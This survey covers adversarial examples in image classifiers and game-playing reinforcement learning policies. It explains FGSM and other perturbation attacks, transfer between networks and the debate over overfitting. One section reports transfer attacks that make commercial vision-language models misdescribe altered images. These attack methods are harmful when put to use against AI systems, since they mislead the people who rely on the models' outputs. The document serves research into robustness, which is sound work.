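# Adversarial examples and overfitting in deep neural networks and deep reinforcement learning policies

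## Adversarial examples, overfitting and learned policies

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong although the correct answer has not changed. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term for images that a deep neural network labelled correctly until the researchers altered the pixels by amounts that people can hardly see. In one published set, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that small changes to the screen images also sharply lowered the scores of networks that had learned to play Atari video games well.

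Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed overfitting, which is roughly fitting the peculiarities of the training data instead of the task. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed them mainly to a different cause. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about the word "overfitting", which people use for at least three different faults.

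### Classifiers and their gradients

An image classifier is a function f that takes a list of pixel values and returns one of k labels. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard data set in the early work, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. In a neural network classifier, the layers use adjustable numbers, the weights θ, to turn the pixels into one score per label. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier returns the most probable label.

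The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how bad the output is for an image x with correct label y. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. The training algorithm moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, then repeats this for the next batch of images.

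An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives a gradient, ∇ₓJ, with one entry per pixel. An entry is positive if brightening the pixel raises the loss and negative if darkening it does, and its size gives the strength of the effect. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, also computes this one efficiently. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

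### Budgets, access and transfer

"Slightly" needs a measure. If the attacker adds a perturbation η to the input x, the perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the rules of the experiment allow, and a norm fixes what counts as large. Three norms recur:

- The maximum norm, ‖η‖∞, is the largest change to any one pixel. A budget in this norm lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.
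- The Euclidean norm, ‖η‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The sum norm, ‖η‖₁, adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can spend the whole budget on a few pixels.

To compare the norms, Huang and colleagues limited each attack to the size, in its own norm, of a uniform change of ε to all d input values. This limit is ε in the maximum norm, ε√d in the Euclidean norm and εd in the sum norm. Their game-playing networks received d = 28,224 values. At ε = 0.001, the maximum norm allows each value to shift by a thousandth of the brightness range, which disappears when the image is stored at the usual 8 bits per pixel. The sum norm allows a total change of about 28, enough to switch 28 values from black to white. Attacks with the same ε can therefore differ greatly in how visible they are.

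Szegedy and colleagues set no budget in advance. They searched for the smallest Euclidean change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The exact problem is hard for a neural network, so they solved it approximately. An attack like this one, which aims for a particular wrong label, is called targeted, while an untargeted attack only has to cause some error. Their comparison with random noise also shows that the size of a change is not the main cause of the errors. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel caused every digit to be misclassified.

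Limiting the norm of a perturbation does not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. The budget is only a proxy for this, and the right value depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 on MNIST, arguing that each pixel there means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and that people can easily read the altered digits. For their best-known photograph, they used 0.007.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute ∇ₓJ directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights but may still know a lot. In one setting that Huang and colleagues tested, the attacker knew the game, the network's architecture and the training algorithm, but not the random starting weights or the trained weights that resulted. In a harder setting, the attacker did not know the training algorithm either.

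In a common black-box method, the attacker trains a replica for the same task, crafts adversarial examples against the replica, and presents them to the target. The method depends on transfer, meaning that an adversarial example built for one model also succeeds against another. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, designed such an attack on a game-playing network that was still learning.

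Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on different data, and that larger perturbations caused more errors. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Examples crafted against a network trained on one half, with a distortion of about 0.06, produced 5.9% errors in a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they scaled the same perturbations up to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

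### How a network learns to play Pong

A classifier learns from examples with correct labels. Reinforcement learning has no such labels. An agent acts in an environment, step by step. At each step it receives a state (a description of the situation), takes an action, and then receives a reward, which is a number, and the next state. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network supplies this rule. The aim of training is a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

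R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1.

Pong, an early video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, is an example. In the version that Behzadan and Munir built, the actions are up, down and stand, and the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 while play continues. A single screen image doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stacked the last four images and gave them to the network as one input. Each image was in greyscale and 84 pixels on a side, which gives the 28,224 values. The network received no description of paddles or balls. Its average score on Pong was 20, against −3 for an expert human and −20.4 for random play.

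In such a game, a good paddle movement earns a reward only when the opponent misses, many frames later, so the algorithm has to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit. Unlike a classifier, the policy also generates its own training data by playing. Huang and colleagues, who attacked policies trained with three algorithms, point out that even the random starting weights affect which states appear in training, so two policies for the same game could conceivably rely on quite different features.

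A deep Q-network (DQN), the method of the 2013 Atari work, estimates a Q-value Q(s, a) for each action, which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing optimally from then on. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. During training the agent mostly does this but sometimes acts at random, and it stores every step in a replay memory. The algorithm draws random batches of stored steps and moves each Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. Random draws help because consecutive frames are nearly identical and make poor training data when used together. In the later form that Behzadan and Munir describe, a periodically refreshed copy of the network computes the target, so the target doesn't change at every update.

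Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), adjusts the action probabilities directly. It collects play with the current policy and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more return the action brings than the policy's average from that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable, but limits how far the new probabilities may diverge from the old ones. This limit is needed because the estimates come from the old policy's play and become unreliable once the new policy starts to reach different states. A later variant, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), replaces the strict limit with a penalty or a cap inside the training objective (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

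*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which trains a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of the expected return from each state (the critic). When an action leads to more return than the critic predicted, the update makes that action more probable. Many copies of the agent play separate copies of the game at the same time and update shared weights every few steps. The agents are usually in different situations, so their combined data are varied enough that A3C does not need a replay memory.

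### Three faults called overfitting

The classical measure of overfitting is the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on the training data and on new data from the same source. One of Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks made no errors on its training images and 1.64% errors on new ones, so its gap was 1.64 percentage points. The gap concerns unaltered inputs only. A much simpler linear classifier in the same experiments had 21.2% errors in training and 20% on new digits, which is no gap at all, yet an average distortion of 0.14 reduced its accuracy to zero. (That is more than twice the distortion that the better network needed, so the poor classifier was in this sense the harder one to fool.)

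Environment overfitting occurs when a policy performs well in its training levels but poorly in similar new ones. Measuring this gap requires testing the policy in levels or states that it did not encounter in training. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) criticized the most common benchmarks for encouraging researchers to train and test in the same environments. They built CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated by a program from numbered seeds. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents with PPO on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The gap was substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000.

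Memorisation refers to a mechanism rather than a measurement. A network memorises when it stores particular training cases, including their noise and mistakes, instead of learning a general rule that would have worked. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) starts from the finding that deep classifiers have enough capacity to do this and develops tests for the same behaviour in reinforcement learning. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) gives an example in which policies trained on one level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse than random play on others.

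Memorisation on this scale produces a large gap. A classifier could, however, store a handful of mislabelled training images and apply a sound rule to everything else, with hardly any gap. A gap can also arise without the network having stored any noise, because there were too few training levels to single out the right rule.

Overfitting can also mean relying on a feature that holds only under training conditions. This can happen even when the generalisation gap is zero. In CoinRun, every level that the generator produces has the coin at the right-hand end, so a policy that heads for the coin and one that heads right will collect it equally often, in training levels and in new ones, if they avoid obstacles equally well. More levels would not help. Cobbe and colleagues' agents with an unlimited supply of levels encountered about two million, and the coin was at the same end in all of them.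 Only a level with the coin somewhere else could distinguish the two policies, because the one that heads right may run past it.

Whether this last fault counts as "overfitting" is partly a matter of taste, although the classical definition excludes it. The distinction still matters when interpreting the evidence. An adversarial attack also takes a model outside its training conditions, but the attacker chooses the change to cause damage, and the resulting error need not come from a misleading feature such as the coin's position on the right.

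### The competing explanations

Researchers have proposed five explanations of adversarial examples, which imply different answers about which of these faults, if any, is responsible. The first is that networks have too little training data, or too little regularisation (penalties and other restraints that discourage needlessly complicated solutions), to learn a sound rule. Goodfellow and colleagues argue instead that networks behave almost linearly in high-dimensional spaces, so very many tiny changes to the input can add up to a big change in the output. A third explanation is that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. The geometric explanation is that some vulnerability is unavoidable, because in a high-dimensional space most correctly classified points lie close to an error even when errors are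 rare. The superposition explanation is that a network layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can exploit the interference. Some of these explanations could be true together. For example, a network that responds almost linearly could also rely on non-robust features.

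## Attacks on trained image classifiers

Attacks on finished classifiers supplied the first evidence about adversarial examples and prompted the first theories of their cause.

### The search for small perturbations

Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest change r that produces a chosen wrong label l is awkward for gradient methods, because a label jumps from one value to another instead of changing smoothly. They therefore replaced the condition f(x + r) = l with a penalty and minimised

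c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss is computed for the wrong label l, so it falls as the network assigns l more probability. The other term keeps the change small, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. The researchers solved the problem with L-BFGS, an optimisation algorithm that estimates curvature from successive gradients, and varied c to find a small change that still produced l. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), the method would find the smallest such change. A network's loss is not convex, so smaller changes than the ones they found may exist.

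The search succeeded on every image tried. The networks included small MNIST classifiers, AlexNet, which labels photographs from the large ImageNet collection, and a network of about a billion weights trained on unlabeled YouTube images. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples transferred between networks of different designs trained on the same MNIST images. The results varied widely between pairs. Changes crafted for one linear classifier, with an average distortion of 0.1, made a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassify 35.9% of images, while random noise of the same size caused no errors. Changes crafted for the two-layer network, with an average distortion of 0.058, caused error rates of 6.6% in a wider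 network of the same type and 2% in a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that first learns to reconstruct its input).

Szegedy et al. tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs might lie in "pockets" so rare that an ordinary test image almost never falls into one, yet so densely spread that almost every image has one nearby. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) turned this comparison into a classifier that labels positive irrational numbers and negative rational numbers "+", and everything else "−". A real number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier separates positive from negative numbers perfectly in any test, although every number has misclassified neighbours. Tanay and Griffin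 point out that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the instability in the weights by computing, for each of AlexNet's eight layers, an upper bound on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. The bounds lie between 2.75 and 11, and their product is about 790,000. A small product would have ruled out large effects from small changes, but as the researchers noted, a large one doesn't show whether such effects occur, because real perturbations may never reach the bound.

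### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the simplest case, a classifier without hidden layers. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w·x plus a constant. If an attacker adds η to the input, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Suppose the attacker may change each input value by at most ε and wants to raise the score. Changing input i by ηᵢ changes the score by wᵢηᵢ, so the best attack adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative, which gives η = ε sign(w). The score then rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is εmn for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. This increase grows with n even though ε stays fixed.

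A 224 × 224 colour photograph has three values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. With an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the aligned change shifts the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03. The aligned change has nearly 400 times the effect, although both changes alter every value by the same amount. In a two-class model that turns a score s into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a shift of 10.5 can move the score from −5 to 5.5, which raises the probability from 0.7% to 99.6%.

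When a model has few inputs, an attack must change each one by much more than when it has many. *Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Li, 2018) gives an example of a model with ten inputs and weights of +1 or −1. The original score is −3, which gives a probability of 5%. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 5, to 2, and the probability to 88%.

Deep networks are not linear, but over a short enough distance any smooth function is nearly so. The loss after a small change is therefore approximately

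J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y).

This has the same form as the linear score, with the gradient in place of the weights. The same argument gives the best perturbation under the maximum norm:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It needs only one gradient computation, whereas L-BFGS needs a long search. For a two-class linear model, it finds exactly the most damaging change. For a deep network, it is a good choice only if the loss stays close to linear across the whole distance ε.

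Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it usually does, because designers make networks behave linearly so they are easier to train. Rectified linear units, for example, pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Sigmoid units have an S-shaped response, but practitioners tune them to operate mostly in the middle, where the curve is almost straight.

### What the one-step attack did

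On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method gave a softmax classifier without hidden layers an error rate of 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1 and assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The researchers had rescaled these images, so this ε was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values. Zhang and Li recount that, at ε = 0.007, GoogLeNet's label for a well-known photograph of a panda changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

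High error rates from such a crude method are some evidence that the networks are close to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested this more directly by moving an image of one digit progressively further along the FGSM direction and tracing the maxout network's scores for all ten labels. The scores followed straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. If the wrong labels had been confined to a fine pocket, a slightly longer step should have left it.

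A nearly linear network should also be confident about pure noise, because a linear score becomes more extreme the further an input lies from the training data. The researchers generated 10,000 noise images and counted an error whenever a classifier assigned any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of them and softmax regression on 59.8%. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs near a stored centre, made no errors. When attacked with FGSM, the RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in the mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on unaltered digits. The RBF network generalises poorly, though, and the researchers failed to train deeper versions because the networks could not fit even the training data.

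### The case against overfitting

In their most informative experiment about overfitting, Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear two-class model, to tell 3s from 7s. The model has one weight per pixel and little capacity to memorise. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on adversarial digits with ε = 0.25. A simple model that fits well can therefore still be very easy to attack.

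"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether averaging many networks removes adversarial examples, as it should if they are quirks of individual networks. The paper trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random seeds and averaged their outputs. This ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those designed against a single member. The result is good evidence that adversarial examples are not caused by accidents of the starting weights or the order of training. It is weaker evidence against overfitting to the data, because all twelve networks learned from the same digits and averaging would not remove a quirk they shared.

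They also tested the suggestion that a classifier learns only to tell the classes apart and would be safer if it also modelled what real digits look like. One such generative model had an error rate of 0.88% on ordinary digits and 97.5% under attack. Training on FGSM examples reduced the vulnerability, but dropout (randomly switching off units during training), a common remedy for overfitting, did not reduce it significantly.

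Their explanation of transfer supports the same argument. Under the linear view, any perturbation whose dot product with the gradient is positive will raise the loss, and will cause an error if it is large enough, so an attacker does not have to find one exact point. An example made for one network will therefore often work against another with similar weights. They argue that the weights are similar because both networks have learned the task, and algorithms that generalise reach roughly the same solution from different samples of the data. On this account, transfer results from successful learning, whereas networks that overfit independently would make different mistakes.

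Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether linear behaviour explains why different models make the same errors on adversarial examples. They crafted examples against a deep maxout network and showed them to a shallow softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice among the nine wrong digits. The figure for the RBF network was 54.3%, which suggests that it also behaves somewhat linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the common errors. Another explanation is that separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features.

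### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin rejected the argument from dimension. The perturbation's effect, w·η, grows with the number of inputs, but so does the original score, w·x, if the weights and pixels keep the same typical values. The ratio between them therefore stays constant. To illustrate this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave about fifty times as many inputs. They added a little noise to both versions and, on each, trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. For the SVMs to misclassify 99% of the test digits, the small images had to change by a Euclidean distance of 4.6 and the large ones by 31. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra inputs had not made the attack easier.

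In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues defended the linear account but corrected Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption that the average weight size m stays fixed as the number of inputs n grows. In practice, the standard way of choosing starting weights gives them a typical size of 1/√n. The shift εmn then becomes ε√n, so vulnerability grows with the square root of the input dimension. For 150,528 inputs, the typical weight is about 0.0026, and the aligned change shifts the score by 2.7, not 10.5. The researchers proved the square-root growth for untrained networks of nearly all common designs. In experiments, it persisted after training but weakened and finally disappeared as they increased regularisation.

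The correction also helps show that the disagreement is about the classifier's weights. With random weights, the terms in w·x largely cancel, so as the dimension grows, the original score stays about the same size while the effect of the aligned change increases. Tanay and Griffin's ratio stays constant only if the weights match the pattern in the images, so that w·x grows too. Their enlarged digits meet this condition because interpolation adds pixels that nearly repeat their neighbours. Higher dimension therefore makes only some linear classifiers more vulnerable.

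Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 pixel image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images per class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Changing its answer means turning the black half grey and then white, and by then a person would change the label too. Tanay and Griffin argued that even the attack on 3s and 7s differs from attacks on deep networks. The change to the digits is easy to see and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the perturbation for GoogLeNet is faint and looks like noise.

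Tanay and Griffin's alternative explanation is boundary tilting. Real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images, and a classifier's boundary extends well beyond it. Suppose that one class lies at −1 and the other at +1 on a horizontal axis, and that the data hardly vary vertically. A vertical boundary through the middle is at distance 1 from both classes. A boundary tilted by 84 degrees still separates them perfectly, but it is only about 0.1 from each class, which makes the classifier far easier to attack. In their calculation, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in the other, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the classifications.

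Overfitting can cause this tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white task with pure noise, so no classifier could get below 2.5% error on new images. A regularised SVM tilted by 3% of a right angle from the line joining the class averages. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted all the noise images, reached zero training error and tilted by 97% of a right angle. Although this SVM was linear, its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from 5% to 92% of a right angle. At the weakest settings, the training error approached zero while the test error rose.

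Because of this resemblance, they hypothesised that adversarial examples in deep networks are also symptoms of overfitting. They didn't test this on a deep network, and one of their results counts against a simple version of it. When they first rescaled every pixel to the same variance, the regularised classifier had a test error of 1.2%, slightly lower than before, and a tilt of 95%. A classifier can thus generalise well with a badly tilted boundary, so tilt doesn't prove overfitting in the classical sense. The idea has lasted nonetheless, and *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

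Iterative attacks, which take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each, raise a different objection to the linear explanation. If the loss were exactly linear, the gradient would never change and the extra steps would gain nothing. Yet Zhang and Li report that iterative attacks succeed much more often than FGSM with smaller perturbations, so the linear explanation is incomplete even close to the image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found, however, that the linear term accounted for most of the damage in their experiments, and that penalising large gradients helped against iterative attacks too. Zhang and Li also report that iterative examples transfer poorly, which would make sense if networks share only the roughly linear part of their response.

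More recently, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, proposed a geometric cause. They consider all the images to which a network assigns a given label with at least 90% confidence, and measure how many dimensions this set fills. Starting from random noise, they follow the gradient until the network is confident, repeat this many times, and compute the participation ratio

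(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where each λⱼ is the variance of the resulting images along one principal direction. The ratio is near 1 if the images vary in a single direction, and equals the number of dimensions if they vary equally in all. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under attack, the confident set filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions. Natural images of one class filled about 10. The authors argue that a set which fills nearly the whole space must pass close to every image.

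Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, as the theory predicts. Whether lower dimension causes the robustness is less certain, because the derivation linking dimension to distance covers only idealised ellipsoids. The measured dimension may also partly reflect the vulnerability it is meant to explain. Every sample starts as independent noise, so if a small change is enough to make a network confident, the samples will still vary in almost every direction and the measured dimension will be high.

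None of these accounts is generally accepted. Zhang and Li wrote in 2018 that there was no well-recognised explanation, and in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis still found no consensus on the mechanism.

### Current vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Because companies keep the weights of their leading models secret, outside attackers depend on transfer from public networks. They alter a source image until one or more of these networks represent it much as they represent a chosen target image. The public networks are often versions of CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give a picture and its description similar internal representations.

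Such attacks still work. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) again used a panda, and GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described the altered image as a dog. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) crafted perturbations on a group of public CLIP models and found that the perturbations transferred to commercial systems and survived ordinary image degradation, such as a screenshot. One test altered an artificial picture of a woman to match CLIP's representation of a man. Shown the original and altered versions side by side, Claude Opus 4.6 described them as two different people.

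*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports the newest figures, from tests on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. With 1,000 image pairs per model, the attack steered the answer to the target in 66.7% of cases on average, compared with about 45% for the best earlier method.

Newer models are not reliably safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) had models judge whether an altered image and text matched, and one attack succeeded in 68.6% of cases against GPT-4.1 Mini and 47.4% against GPT-5 Mini.

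All these rates depend on how the researchers define success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes a strict test that requires the answer to reach a similarity score of 0.9. On this test, its own attack succeeded in 15% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, 4.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 3.3% against GPT-5.4 in the same mode. An attacker can therefore often move a description towards the target, but seldom makes it match closely.

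Transfer also depends on how closely the networks are related. In preliminary tests for *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack that succeeded in 82% of cases on a CLIP image encoder succeeded in 52% on a related encoder and in 45% and 39% on two encoders outside the CLIP family. Some image attacks hardly transfer at all. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) contrasts text attacks that transferred between open vision-language models with earlier image attacks that did not. Those images were meant to make models comply with harmful requests, and they failed on other models in the same suite even when attackers had optimised them against eight models at once.

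These results make it hard to attribute adversarial examples to small training sets such as MNIST's 60,000 digits, but they do not rule out overfitting to shared data. Public and commercial models may have been trained on many of the same images, and outsiders cannot check whether they were.

### Signs of overfitting in a finished model

The generalisation gap concerns only unaltered inputs, so an attack on test images does not measure it. Attacking the training images as well is more informative. One of Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks labelled every training digit correctly, yet an average distortion of 0.058 made it fail on all of them. For networks of the same design trained on half the data, the distortion needed was 0.058 to 0.062 on digits outside their training data. Fitting the training images perfectly had therefore given little or no protection against small changes to them.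 In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a network performs better on its training examples than on new ones.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that their networks' input gradients and vulnerability to attack differed strikingly between training and test images. They suggest that away from the training data, a network may fall back towards the large gradients it had before training. They also observed that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve test accuracy while severely damaging robustness, so a falling test error does not show that a network is becoming harder to attack.

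Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks of two sizes on one half of MNIST and only the smaller design on the other half, which allows a further comparison. Each cell below gives the error rates when each network in a pair is tested on adversarial examples made for the other.

| What the two networks share | Distortion about 0.06 | Enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, but not design | 26.2% and 6.3% | 98% and 96% |
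| Design, but not training images | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| Neither | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |

Random noise of 0.1 caused fewer than 3% errors, so much of the weakness comes from the task rather than from one sample of digits. But at the larger distortion, shared training images mattered far more than a shared design, which suggests that part of the weakness depends on the sample. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three networks. It is consistent with Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion that overfitting does not fully explain the weakness, and with the suspicion that it explains part of it.

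Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that if a two-layer network has random weights, one step along the gradient is very likely to flip the sign of its output. The step is only about 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the number of inputs, or one part in 388 for 150,528 inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a wider range of networks. These networks are untrained, so overfitting is not necessary for this kind of sensitivity. But they also have not learned a task, and their outputs have no correct values, so these results do not show how much of a trained network's vulnerability has the same origin.

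A researcher cannot tell from a classifier's error rate under FGSM whether it relies on a coincidence in its training sample or on a faint pattern that also predicts the label in new images, because FGSM can exploit either one in the same way. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher has to know how well the pattern predicts labels in new data, or change the training data and see whether the weakness changes too.

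## Attacks on the images that game-playing policies see

The fast gradient sign method works by increasing a loss, and a classifier's loss compares its output with a correct label. Video game frames have no labels for the correct action, so an attack on a policy needs a substitute. It also needs a measure of success other than counting errors, because a wrong action may lose a point, lose the game or have no effect on the score.

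*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attack on a deep reinforcement learning system: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. An attack on the observations does not change the game itself. In Pong, for example, it could change where the ball appears in the image the network receives without moving the ball in the game.

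### From labels to actions

Huang and colleagues used the policy's preferred action in place of the correct label, so raising the cross-entropy loss makes that action less probable. The method relies on the preferred action being a good one, and they attacked only policies that played well. The same attack could improve the score of a bad policy.

A DQN needs an extra step. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, which amounts to a probability of one for that action and zero for the rest. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves these probabilities exactly as they were, so the gradient is zero for almost every input and gives the attacker no direction. Huang and colleagues therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax, which gives action a the probability

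exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Q-values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, become probabilities of 41%, 34% and 25%, and these change smoothly with the pixels. The softmax serves only to craft the perturbation. During play, the network still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the d input values. If the loss is close to linear, the most damaging perturbation η depends on the norm that limits it:

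- Under the maximum norm, η = ε sign(g), which is ordinary FGSM.
- Under the Euclidean norm, η = ε√d · g/‖g‖₂, so each value moves in proportion to its effect on the loss.
- Under the sum norm, the attacker ranks the values by the size of their gradient and pushes the top ones as far as they will go, until the total change reaches εd.

In one Pong example, the sum-norm attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the DQN's paddle missed the real ball.

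### Four Atari games

Huang and colleagues trained policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, TRPO and A3C. For each combination of game and algorithm, they started five training runs from different random weights. They kept up to three policies that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. Some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, had only one qualifying policy. All the networks had the same design, and each reported result is an average over ten rollouts, or complete runs of play.

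In many cases, a maximum-norm attack with ε = 0.001 cut the score by at least half. An 8-bit image cannot represent a change this small, so an attacker could not deliver it by altering the picture on a screen and would have to change the network's input after preprocessing.

For the same ε, sum-norm attacks did the most damage, by changing a few pixels a lot. Attacks harmed DQN policies more than the others, especially maximum-norm attacks in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The reason is unclear. The comparison used at most three policies for each combination of game and training algorithm, and the amount of training may have differed, since TRPO and A3C each trained for 200 million steps and DQN trained for two days.

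The attacks also transferred between policies. They worked best when the attacker had the target's own weights, less well when the perturbations were made using another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least well when that policy was trained with a different algorithm. Even then, they significantly lowered the score in most games, particularly at larger ε. Sum-norm perturbations were nearly as effective after transfer between algorithms in most combinations. One possible reason is the fake ball, which could affect any network that has learned to follow the real one.

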